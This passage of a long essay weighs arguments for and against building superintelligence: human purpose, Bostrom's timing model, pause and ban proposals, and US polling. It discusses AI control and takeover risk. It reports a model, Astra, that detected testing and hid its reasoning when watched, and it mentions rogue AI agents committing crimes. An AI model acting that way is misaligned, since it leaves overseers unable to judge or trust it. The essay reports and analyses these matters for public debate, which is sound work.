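Whether this is fair depends on what the machine would do when people got something wrong. If a village insisted on designing its own footbridge and the machine secretly corrected every drawing, the villagers wouldn't really have designed it. If the machine let them build a bridge that collapsed and killed three people, the design would be their own, but it would be hard to defend the machine's failure to step in. It might instead step in only to prevent deaths. The villagers could then build an ugly bridge in the wrong place and have to walk the long way round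 for forty years. They would have made a real decision with real consequences, even though the machine could have made a better one.

The Danish army could presumably stop the next Danish election. It won't, and nobody thinks its power to do so makes Danish elections a pretence. Alexander says we have already handed our governments to soldiers in this sense, and that handing them to democratic AIs would differ mainly in being "more final".

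The finality is a real difference, because armies consist of citizens who can change their minds, and they depend on the rest of the country for food and recruits. A superintelligence would not depend on people in either way. Somebody would also have to decide which mistakes it should prevent, and if it could change that decision by itself, the villagers would have their bridge only as long as it allowed them to. People might reasonably dislike depending on its restraint. But their decisions could still be real under such an insecure arrangement, and a critic who wants people to make real decisions may prefer it to having no arrangement at all.

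The objection is stronger when the goal is for people to be needed. If the machine could cure a patient today but leaves her to a human doctor so that he can feel useful, she is worse off for his sake. Both would know it, and he would probably feel worse than if he had retired. A gentler version could therefore give people real decisions more easily than necessary work.

### What people at the companies say

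Several people at the AI companies have said that they want humans to stay in control. Mowshowitz reports that Jan Leike, who leads research on alignment, disavows what Ball calls the silent consensus. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, wants people to use AI to monitor and control other AI. Under his plan, aligned systems would stay ahead of misaligned ones and use their lead to keep them too weak to endanger the world. Barak also says that on the current path this won't succeed and people will quickly lose control. Mowshowitz calls Barak's post excellent of its kind, but points out that the plan requires a cap on the rate of progress and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

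In the denial described earlier, Amodei welcomes much of the work that AI could do from start to finish, but he may want limits on AI that builds its own successors. Such AI could improve too fast for people to control it or adjust. He adds that people may prefer to do some things themselves even when AI does them better, and that society, government and others will each have to settle some of these questions.

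Amodei's critics aren't satisfied. Williams thinks one can reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's writing, and even more easily from what other Anthropic leaders have said. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* mentions an old company slide, made public in a lawsuit, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". It also objects that any legitimate democratic process would begin by asking whether to build the technology at all. Amodei would let the public influence how AI behaves, but nobody voted for the race to build it. This is a good objection to how the companies are making the decision, though the public might vote yes on certain conditions.

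This argument depends less on Amodei's sincerity than on whether his aim is achievable. OpenAI has come closest to admitting that it may not be. In a November 30 essay described in Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, write that even a perfectly aligned system may be beyond human control if it is far beyond human understanding. They want limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence may become, and say they would rather never build it than give up humanity's control over its own future.

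Altman and Brockman thus accept a conditional form of the argument, but they still think it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Their own warning about control would apply if their limit allowed machines that far exceed the best humans in every field. A lower limit would mean stopping short of superintelligence, at least until the limit was raised. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the essay doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

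### Worse than what?

Even if every gentler version were impossible, it wouldn't follow that all critics should oppose building superintelligence. Someone with Huntington's disease might expect life after superintelligence to be rather aimless and still want it, because otherwise he would die at fifty. He thinks the promised future is worse than it could be but better than the present, so he has reason to ask for improvements but not for a ban.

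Piper's complaint is partly of this kind. In a passage that Hanania quotes, she says that with powerful AI we "could do so much better". She may be too hopeful, but anyone who wants to persuade her to support a ban has to show that the better world is unachievable, not just that she dislikes the one being offered.

A critic may also think that nobody can prevent superintelligence. The resigned man at an AI lab told Teslo that "we cannot stop at this point". If he is right, opposing superintelligence wastes effort that should go into shaping it. But Ball says people in the industry accept its silent consensus because it feels inevitable, not because they think it is good, and believing that something is inevitable can help make it happen. Common Dreams reports that Wang has asked the industry to rethink the same assumption. Teslo has also met people in the industry who want an outside force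 to stop them because they feel unable to stop by themselves. Their helplessness is a poor reason for people outside the industry to give up, since a law could force the industry to stop.

People can campaign for a ban and also prepare for its failure. Alexander recommends roughly this. As Zvi Mowshowitz summarises his position, people should work for a global pause while also improving the chances of surviving without one, because a pause probably won't happen. Alexander worries that the two efforts can conflict. If companies that take safety seriously stop alone, and their most careful employees resign, less careful people may continue the race. Mowshowitz thinks anyone who helps to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop, and that resignations which raise the alarm obviously work. The conflict is sharpest for engineers, who can't both resign and influence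 the next model. A voter can write to her representative in favour of a ban and also ask what would happen to her pension and her vote if it failed.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a critic values the present world at 50, the promised future she dislikes at 40 and a better future at 80. If building superintelligence leads to the better future with probability p, and otherwise to the one she dislikes, it is worth 80p + 40(1 − p), or 40 + 40p. This is more than the present world's 50 if p is above 25 percent. At exactly 25 percent, she would think the disliked future three times as likely as the better one and be indifferent about building.

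If building also carries a 10 percent risk of losing everything, which she values at 0, and p is the chance of the better future if that doesn't happen, then building is worth 0.9 × (40 + 40p). To justify building, p has to exceed about 39 percent. At a 20 percent risk, it has to exceed about 56 percent. If the risk is above 37.5 percent, she shouldn't choose to build even if the better future is guaranteed in every other case.

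Mowshowitz would put p very low and the risk well above 10 percent. Piper is more hopeful about p. Alexander might question the value of 40 for the handed-over world, since he finds it plausible that good AI rulers would serve people better than their present rulers do. If that world is worth 60 and the risk is 10 percent, building is worth at least 54, even if p is zero. Zhou would presumably lower the 40. If it were 10, with the same risk, p would have to exceed about 65 percent for building to be worth more than the present world's 50. The man at the AI lab would object to the 50, because he doesn't think anyone can choose to keep the present world.

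A critic who thinks building superintelligence is a mistake can still have good reason to work on a gentler version. Suppose she thinks p is only 10 percent, with the same 10 percent risk of losing everything. Building is then worth 39.6, about 10 points less than the present. Lowering the chance that anyone builds superintelligence by one percentage point would gain her about 0.1. If somebody is almost certain to build it, raising p by one percentage point would gain her 0.36. So she should work on the gentler version unless the same effort would lower the chance of building by at least three and a half times as many percentage points as it would raise p.

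Someone who believes that every gentler version must collapse would reply that nothing she does can raise p, so all her effort should go into stopping. But she would need to be very sure. If a year's work on better arrangements could raise p by even one point, a year's work on stopping would have to lower the chance of building superintelligence by about three and a half points to do as much good.

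## The case for building superintelligence without long delay

The critic who scores the present world at 50 can't live in it for ever. She and most of the people she knows will probably die within a few decades. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, mainly from ageing and disease. If superintelligence could cure what kills them, every year of delay would mean many preventable deaths.

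Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks how much danger people should accept to avoid the harm of delay. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who might die during a bypass operation but has only months to live without it. He thinks this comparison fits better than the common one with Russian roulette. In an interview quoted by Futurism, he reversed the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, saying it was even more probable that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

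### Forty years or 1,400

Suppose a person can expect to live L more years without superintelligence and M more years if it arrives and works, and the chance that it kills everyone at once is p. Building it raises her expected lifespan when (1 − p) × M is greater than L.

Bostrom sets L at 40, because people worldwide live to about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. For M, he supposes medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, roughly 0.07 percent a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average, and most would eventually die of something like an accident. Building superintelligence then raises expected lifespan if p is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

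As IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026) points out, Bostrom offers no clinical evidence that anyone could live so long, but his argument doesn't depend on the full 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the tolerable risk would still be 33 percent. If the treatments arrived ten years after the launch, the 97 percent figure would fall only to 96.

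The 97 percent figure is based on an average, which doesn't show how the years of life are distributed. A launch that was certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the rest 1,400 years each would also pass the test, since 3 percent of 1,400 is 42, but hardly anyone would approve of it. Bostrom treats the comparison as a starting point and adds factors it omits.

### Waiting for a safer machine

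People could also wait while researchers make the machine safer, although some of them would die in the meantime. In Bostrom's model, a person's yearly risk of death is m₀ = 1/40 before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The chance that the launch kills everyone starts at p₀ and falls at a steady rate r. If the launch happens after t years, her expected remaining years are:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) × 1/m₁

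The first term counts the years she can expect to live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance that she lives to see it by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years she would then have. E(t) is highest at:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time to launch is now.

Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year. The first year of waiting lowers the risk by two percentage points. But one person in forty dies during that year, and four-fifths of them, or 2 percent of the population, would have survived an immediate launch. The gain and the loss nearly cancel, and the best delay is eight months. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the first year lowers it by five points and the loss is little more than one point, so the best delay is 9.4 years.

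At this rate of progress, the best time to launch is always when the risk has fallen to about 19 percent, unless it started lower. Most people would be horrified by a one-in-five chance of killing everybody. The figure is so high because the model counts extinction only as the loss of the remaining years of people now alive.

In Bostrom's model, the best delay is short when safety research is very fast, because the danger soon passes. It is often short when research is very slow too, because waiting achieves little. It is longest when disaster is nearly certain at the start and research makes slow but real progress. If the risk starts at 99 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, the best delay is 35 years. For a starting risk of 95 percent, the published table gives 14.3 years, but Bostrom's formula gives 31.4.

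Many people care less about the distant future, so he then tries discounting the value of future years by 3 percent a year. The ordinary 40 years become worth about 18 present years, and the 1,400 become worth only about 33, because the later centuries count for almost nothing. The long life is then less than twice as valuable as the short one, and the tolerable risk in the now-or-never comparison falls from 97 percent to 44 percent.

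Bostrom also considers that life after superintelligence might be twice as good as life now, which makes people more impatient. Finally, he allows for risk aversion. Few people would toss a coin that doubled their remaining years on heads and killed them on tails, which suggests that they value extra years less when they already have many. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these delays for a risk that falls by a tenth each year:

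| Starting risk | All years count equally | 3% discount rate | 3% discount rate, later life twice as good | The same, with risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | none | none |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | none | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years | 12.5 years |
| 95% | 15.5 years | 17.4 years | 12.8 years | 14.1 years |

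The delay depends mostly on the starting risk, which experts disagree widely about. Paul Christiano, who was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency until this year, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50 percent if people build AI as fast as they can (Christiano 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). A takeover might not kill everyone, so his estimate doesn't directly match the 50 percent row, but someone who shared it could use Bostrom's model to argue for waiting most of a decade.

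### The grandfather and the granddaughter

The best date to launch superintelligence also differs from person to person. Suppose a grandfather can expect to live another eight years and his granddaughter another seventy. If the risk from launching starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best date under Bostrom's first formula is today for him and 14 years from now for her. Her best date is probably even later, because the formula spreads her risk of death evenly over her life, although children very rarely die.

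The grandfather might prefer a delay for her sake, and she might want a launch in time to save him. Bostrom thinks such wishes roughly cancel out across a population. People who are poor or miserable also have reason to want an earlier date, since they have less to lose. If policy gives extra weight to the worst off, as many philosophers think it should, the best date for everyone moves earlier. Bostrom finds that the young populations of poor countries don't reverse this, because people there still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

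### If the long life lacked purpose

In the model so far, a year of life after superintelligence is worth at least as much as a year now. Someone who fears a life without purpose would disagree. If she values a year after superintelligence at q times a present one, building superintelligence raises the value of her expected life when (1 − p) × q × M is greater than L.

If the risk of extinction is 10 percent and all years count equally, q has to fall below about 3 percent to reverse the answer. She would have to value a healthy year in the promised future at less than twelve days of her present life. Even a year of Peer's life, spent carving furniture legs, might be worth more than that.

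With the 3 percent discount rate, building is no longer justified if q, the value of later years relative to present ones, is below 62 percent. That threshold rises to 70 percent at a 20 percent risk, and at a 50 percent risk later years would have to be better than present ones. If q is below 56 percent, even a perfectly safe superintelligence wouldn't be worth having. The best delay also depends on q. With a 20 percent starting risk and progress of a tenth a year, it is 2.6 years if later years are as good as present ones, but about ten years if they are worth 70 percent as much.

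The critic who scored the present at 50 and the promised future at 40 has a q of 80 percent, if she meant those scores as values per year. She should accept a risk of up to 30 percent with the discount rate and up to 96 percent without it. The undiscounted figure is so high because 1,400 years at a score of 40 add up to far more than 40 years at a score of 50. A loss of purpose can therefore change the answer only for someone who gives little weight to the distant centuries or thinks the loss is very large.

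The size of the loss people would feel is hard to predict. Bostrom cites a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds valued their current lives so highly that they would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The people who made decisions for them expected them to give up more. Critics of a future without work may likewise underestimate how much people would value living in it. But the patients had already spent a lifetime being needed, and Lederman would add that people can be content and still have lost something.

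Some people hold what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, that dying before about seventy is a misfortune but living far beyond it adds little. The best delay would then be much longer, since a launch could deprive the young of the ordinary lifespan they expect and offer them little of value beyond it. Bostrom suspects that people hold this view because old age now brings pain, loneliness and dependence, which the new medicine would remove. That is probably part of the explanation, but some people worry about endless repetition rather than ill health.

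A person who found the long life empty could refuse the treatment, but she would still have to live out her forty years in the new world, where perhaps nobody would need her.

### What the patient wants

Commenters on the forum LessWrong raised a more basic objection to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which is that people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. They want their children to flourish, they don't want the world to end, and some want to live in a world they understand. One commenter complained that in Bostrom's surgery analogy, a planner decides when to operate and the patient's preferences don't count.

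Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences, and said he doesn't endorse the paper's standpoint as the whole truth. He thinks of it as one view in a "moral parliament", in which several ethical views each get a say, and he wanted to find out what follows from it. This is a fair defence of the paper as philosophy, but it also means that the 97 percent figure comes from only one of those views and shouldn't be quoted as the judgment of them all.

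The surgery comparison also has a problem with consent. A surgeon can't operate on a patient who refuses, even if the operation would probably lengthen her life, but a launch would put eight billion people at risk whether or not they consented. Another commenter noted that many religious and conservative people find the prospect of biological immortality repellent. They would still bear the risk if they declined the treatment. For someone who would refuse the extra years, M is no greater than L, so the effect on her own lifespan can't justify any risk.

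A defender can reply that delay doesn't have everyone's consent either. The man with Huntington's disease might gladly take the risk, and a government that made him wait until he died would be overruling him. Since no choice suits everybody, the decision needs a procedure that people accept, such as a vote. The current pace would probably lose a vote in the United States. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, notes that two-thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, though they might answer differently if asked whether they would wait ten more years for a cure for Alzheimer's.

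Commenters also pointed out that failure might be worse than death, because the people who control the machines could keep everyone else in inescapable servitude. If every failure meant 1,400 years as bad as present years are good, the tolerable risk of failure would fall from 97 percent to just under 49 percent. Another reader answered that masters whose machines did everything better would have no economic use for servants. But some rulers have enjoyed dominating people for its own sake, so this argument makes servitude less likely without ruling it out.

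### People who haven't been born

In an interview with Bostrom, Steven Levy of *Wired* objected that ordinary death is very different from extinction, because after extinction nobody else is born. According to Futurism, Bostrom answered that he had been very concerned about that, but that the paper was about what would be best for people who exist now. He deliberately left out future generations, along with digital minds and other matters he calls "arcane".

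Leaving out future generations greatly affects the result. Suppose we care only about whether humanity survives, and that other dangers, such as engineered plagues, carry a 0.1 percent risk of extinction each year. That risk replaces each person's 2.5 percent yearly chance of death as the drawback of waiting. If the risk from superintelligence again starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the same formula gives a best delay of 29 years, up from eight months. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make humanity's survival more likely.

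On this view, delay has its own risks. McAleese (2022) observes in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that a superintelligence could protect people from most other threats, including those from synthetic biology, so waiting leaves them exposed for longer. Delay tends to reduce the total danger if the risk from AI is high compared with the other risks, and to increase it if the risk from AI is low. Binder's 2021 essay *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. It also warned that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher risk, as Bostrom's figures show.

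The commenters argued about which view is closer to what people want. One said that climate rules and nuclear waste sites are evidence that voters care about people decades or centuries away. Bostrom replied that governments spend much less on such things than on their present citizens, and that they run up debts for later generations to pay. He is right about the spending, but a government's low spending on future generations doesn't show that it is indifferent to whether they exist. The commenter had objected that the paper treats extinction with that kind of indifference.

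Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for acceleration and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58, so Bostrom's arithmetic would give him more reason to hurry than most people have, but he mainly worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

### What a halt would do to growth

A pause would delay more than medicine. Some opponents compare it to a pause on electricity in 1880, which would have held back most other technologies too. They reason that once machines can replace human labour, the workforce can grow as fast as factories can make chips and robots. In simple growth models, economies then grow at least ten times as fast as they do now. AI would be responsible for nearly all of that growth, so people who wanted to stop AI couldn't treat it as a single exception to their support for growth.

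A temporary pause, however, would postpone this growth and need not prevent it. Suppose AI could raise growth from 2 percent a year to 20 percent, starting either now or in five years. After 20 years, people would be 38 times as rich as they are today without the delay and 17 times as rich with it. With the delay, they would become 38 times as rich about four and a half years later. That wait would be serious for a family in Malawi that is short of food during those years, but it would matter much less to a Norwegian, who may not notice much difference between 17 and 38 times his present income.

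A pause on more powerful AI would also leave today's models in use. Rodriguez thinks they could still transform science, medicine and the economy, because people have barely begun to exploit them. But most proposals for a pause would limit the supply of advanced chips, which companies also need to train robots. Plan A, which would delay superintelligence until 2040, forecasts that the American economy will grow by 50 percent in 2032. If that is roughly right, the delay wouldn't halt growth. Pethokoukis thinks the forecast is absurd, but if he is right, opponents of a pause may be exaggerating how much people would lose from one.

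A halt that never ended would be another matter, since people would then lose most of the growth for good.

### Swift to harbour, slow to berth

Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that companies should develop superintelligence quickly and then pause before using it widely. Once the system exists, safety researchers can study it directly instead of guessing what it will be like, and they can use it to help with their work.

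In his more detailed model, safety research on the finished machine cuts the risk by 70 percent a year for the first few months, 25 percent a year for another year, then 5 or 10 percent a year, and finally 2 percent. The risk therefore falls by almost half in the first 16 months. If the machine were ready today and had a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, the best pause would last 16 months and leave a risk of about 10 percent. If it were ten years away, the best plan would be to build it immediately, if that were possible, and then pause for 16 months.

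A medical breakthrough could justify a much longer wait. If doctors learned to slow ageing without superintelligence, fewer people would die while safety research continued. Bostrom imagines a treatment that cuts age-related decline by 90 percent within five years. Fewer lives would then be lost in a fifty-year wait than in a ten-year wait now. One commenter complained that he never estimated how likely such advances are, although they seem the most reasonable alternative for saving lives. Replying to another reader, Bostrom agreed that better longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, but noted that progress has been slow so far.

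He is more worried about how a pause would work in practice. It could come too early and leave people unwilling to pause again when it mattered. Careful developers might stop while less scrupulous ones carried on, or armies might take over the work in secret. If chips kept improving during the pause, AI might advance abruptly once it ended. Enforcing a worldwide ban might also require a dangerous amount of surveillance and control.

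A short pause might also become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Leaders could intend to launch and still keep putting it off, like a swimmer hesitating beside a cold lake. Bostrom adds that the people who control the decision will usually be neither very old nor very ill, so waiting a few more decades will suit them, and that by the time they grow old, younger people with the same reason to wait will have replaced them. He defended his general position again on *The a16z Show* on November 19, 2026, where he called a lifespan of 1,200 to 1,400 years "a quite conservative lower bound". IBTimes UK describes the pause he has in mind as a temporary one that allows time for safety work.

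He thinks a relatively attractive way to pause is for the leading developer to use its lead time for extra precautions. This needs no new authority and ends automatically when a rival catches up. But he puts the present lead at a small number of months, which may be less than the 16 his model calls for. A US-China agreement to suspend large training runs for a fixed period could provide more time.

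The plan also relies on companies testing the finished machine and acting on the results. Rodriguez describes how OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that its model Astra was extremely good at hacking. About half the time, Astra could tell it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't say whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A company that released Astra without that assurance may not wait 16 months with a superintelligence.

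How much Bostrom disagrees with those who want to slow down now depends on how soon the fast part of his plan would end. More than 1,300 employees of American AI companies have signed a letter asking the government to support international tools for slowing the automation of AI research. Fist and Khan write in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that the letter implies the companies are close to automating that research completely. If so, little of the fast part remains, and Bostrom and the signatories may disagree mainly about how long to stop.

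## The case for a pause or a ban

Bostrom would pause for a year or so once superintelligence is ready. Many other people want AI companies to stop before they build it. The best-known appeal for this, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute launched on October 22, 2025, sets no time limit. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. More than 71,000 people have now signed.

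### What the campaigners want

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that would last until scientists broadly agreed that people could build it safely and keep it under control. The ban would also need "strong public buy-in" before anyone lifted it. The accompanying text lists concerns from economic obsolescence and lost dignity to extinction, so a nurse can sign because she fears that nobody will need her, even if extinction isn't her main concern. But if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, the ban would last only if enough other people shared her fear to prevent strong public buy-in.

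Some prominent signatories want superintelligence eventually, or at least don't rule it out. In quotations collected in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio describes what researchers must work out to advance safely toward superintelligence. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, says the proposal isn't a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures. Others seem to object to superintelligence itself. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore calls building it immoral and completely unnecessary, and Prince Harry says AI should serve humanity, "not replace it".

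Mowshowitz also signed. In his *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, he interprets the request narrowly, as letting companies go on making ordinary AI but not take a step with a substantial chance of producing a superintelligence. In its open letter of March 2023, the same institute had gone further and asked for an immediate halt of at least six months to training anything more powerful than GPT-4. On Mowshowitz's reading, a prohibition would have changed little in October 2025. It would probably stop much more now that companies are close to automating AI research.

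Yudkowsky and Soares want something stricter, to prevent human extinction. Their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes an international treaty under which nobody could own more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without inspectors watching. According to Adler's review, they expect humanity could learn to align a superintelligence by trial and error, as it learned to fly, if it could survive the errors. Yudkowsky's essays on fun theory describe a superintelligence he would be glad to live with, so his support for a ban isn't evidence that he dislikes the promised future.

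The neuroscientist Erik Hoel draws on all three grounds in an essay for his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective (2026). He drafted it on the 25th anniversary of the September 11 attacks and compares American voters to the passengers on Flight 93, who voted before attacking the hijackers. He had become sceptical about AI after GPT-4 and worried more about art and education than about extinction. The summer's mathematical results and a series of crimes by rogue AI agents changed his mind. He now wants voters and their representatives to take control from the companies immediately.

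On extinction, Hoel cites the physicist Arthur Compton, who said he would have stopped the first atomic bomb test if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been above three in a million. If the risk from superintelligence started at 20 percent and fell by a tenth each year, it would take about 105 years to fall that low, and almost everyone now alive would be dead by then.

Hoel's other concern is disempowerment, which he thinks is worse than death. He quotes Thomas Paine's principle that "every age and generation must be as free to act for itself" as those before it, and says superintelligence would rob our children of this freedom. A ban also restricts the next generation, but they could repeal it.

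In Congress, the main argument for a ban is the risk of losing control of superintelligence. On September 3, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban it permanently. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

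The calls grew more urgent in November, after Wang, Meta's AI chief, wrote that superintelligence was arriving. Common Dreams reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari said a pause and a ban could not wait until 2027. Sanders asked the new Democratic majority to pass both, along with a national moratorium on data centres. He argues that humanity can't control these systems. He also makes an argument from consent, that a handful of "Big Tech oligarchs" should not decide humanity's future. Neither argument quite explains why the ban should be permanent, because Sanders would need another reason to forbid superintelligence if engineers learned to control it and the public wanted it.

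An essay on the left-wing site ZNetwork objects to AI even if regulation works, income is shared well and nobody uses the technology for harm. Machines would still look after children, comfort the lonely, cook and plan people's days, and the writer thinks people would gradually lose the ability to do these things. He writes that some would call this a utopia, but to him it looks "highly dystopian". He also has the usual fears about surveillance, fraud and extinction. He imagines a switch that could let AI development carry on, pause it until a trusted body approves a plan, or end it for ever. He leans towards ending it and would campaign for a pause in the meantime.

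### A pause for the sake of purpose

Even if superintelligence would be perfectly safe, a critic might worry about the life it would bring. She can't tell whether that life would be good or bad, and this is enough reason to pause, because building superintelligence is harder to undo than waiting.

On the scale used earlier, she values the present at 50. She thinks the promised future is equally likely to be worth 80 or 20, so building now is worth 50 on average and she has no preference between the two. Suppose a ten-year pause would show her which it is. She would build if the answer was 80 and keep the present if it was 20, so waiting is worth the average of 80 and 50, or 65. Keeping a decision open has some value when one choice is permanent and the other isn't, as the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher argued in 1974 about developing unspoilt land.

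The case for a pause depends heavily on whether the decision to build superintelligence can be reversed. If people could live with it for ten years and then switch it off, they would learn more by trying it than by pausing. That might be possible if the machine did what its makers intended. But a country that had trained no doctors for forty years could hardly turn off the machines that had replaced them. Its people would also have grown up without the habits that the older way of life required, and many of them might not see what they were missing. They would then be unlikely to vote to go back, whatever they had lost.

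The argument also works only if she learns something from the pause. Ten years with today's AI could show how people cope when they lose their jobs, and whether governments will pay them. Because people would still need each other, those years would show much less about deep redundancy, which many of these critics fear most. Waiting might do more good by giving people time to prepare, for instance to build up a public fund or write a law on which decisions must be left to people.

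Learning more helps her only if it might change her decision. Suppose medicine alone would make even a purposeless future worth 60. The future would then be worth either 80 or 60, both better than the present, so she should build superintelligence either way. The much longer lives Bostrom considers could easily make even a purposeless future better than the present, unless she cares little about the distant centuries.

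### The people who can't wait

The man with Huntington's disease would say that a pause is irreversible too, because if he dies in its seventh year, nobody can give him the choice back. At the present rate, about 620 million people would die in ten years, roughly one in thirteen of those now alive.

The example can also count the people who die during the pause. If they are assumed to get nothing, the value of waiting falls from 65 to 60, which is still more than the 50 from building at once. This assumption overstates the loss, because they would live through part of the pause. But if the promised future is worth either 80 or 60, waiting lowers the value from 70 to about 65 and gains nothing in return. The deaths alone therefore don't rule out a pause, but they decide against it whenever it is unlikely to change what people do afterwards.

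Averages also hide who gains and who loses from a pause. A healthy professor who enjoys being needed gains ten more years of a life she likes, partly by making a dying man wait. He has a much stronger complaint if the wait is for the sake of her sense of purpose than if it is so that everyone survives. Pausing to protect a sense of purpose comes uncomfortably close to the narcissism that Lederman complained of.

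The objection is weaker when it concerns the poor. Children who die of malaria usually die for lack of a bed net, a vaccine or a clinic, all of which already exist. Rich countries could pay for them during a pause. Their failure to do so thus far is hardly an argument for superintelligence, though it suggests that they might not pay during a pause either. The man with Huntington's needs a discovery, which generosity cannot replace. Existing AI might help find it, and some signatories of the Statement want companies to focus on medical tools.

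### Have people agreed?

Pollsters have asked Americans many questions related to building superintelligence, including what they think of the pace of AI development. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of US adults, published on October 8, in which 64 percent called the pace "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow". About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said this about protecting workers.

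Question wording affects survey results on general attitudes toward AI less than one might expect. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys of random samples, and all five found more people negative than positive. In the largest, a Pew survey of 3,488 adults from June 22 to 28, 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and 9 percent were more excited than concerned. Roser left out polls of people who sign themselves up because these can be badly wrong.

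Poll results on whether to stop AI development depend heavily on how the question is worded. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, offered adults four choices. El Balad's Arabic report on the poll, *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, gives the full results. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) describes a Politico poll that contrasted a pause with carrying on. Data for Progress asked likely voters about the Sanders and Casar proposal, according to Common Dreams. The Future of Life Institute commissioned Bryson Gillette's survey *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025).

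| Poll | Sample and date | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults, published September 30, 2026 | Stop powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, slow down, keep the same pace or speed up | 30% stop, 47% slow down, 14% same pace, 5% speed up |
| Politico, in The Blaze | 2,064 US adults online, September 13–15, 2026 | Pause AI development to reduce the risks, or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue |
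| Data for Progress, in Common Dreams | More than 1,300 likely voters, published September 9, 2026 | Pause advanced AI for a time and ban superintelligence for good | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Bryson Gillette | 2,000 US adults, September 29 to October 5, 2025 | An immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe | Just under two-thirds support |

Support for a halt more than doubles between the first row and the third. Many people who would choose a pause over carrying on seem to prefer a slowdown when that is an option. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that very few of the 2,051 adults YouGov surveyed from September 16 to 18 wanted to stop AI completely. Most thought America had to develop it faster than China, and many hoped for medical breakthroughs. In June, voters polled for AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) chose mandatory safety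 standards over every alternative they saw.

Most of these questions are about danger. Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?", and 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned. People can have this concern and still look forward to a life without work. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 71 percent expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years. This is also weak evidence that people object to a life without work, because some of those who expect fewer jobs may welcome the change.

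The Bryson Gillette survey comes closest to asking whether people want the promised future. Its respondents read about the dispute over building "superhuman AI", described as far exceeding the best humans at virtually every mental task, and then rated the arguments. Two-thirds thought that creating abundance was a good reason to develop it, and 58 percent said the same of ending disease, ageing and death. But 61 percent thought the transformation of human society and values was a good reason not to develop it, slightly fewer than the 66 percent who said so of extinction. Since majorities accepted the reasons on both sides, we can't tell which they would put first.

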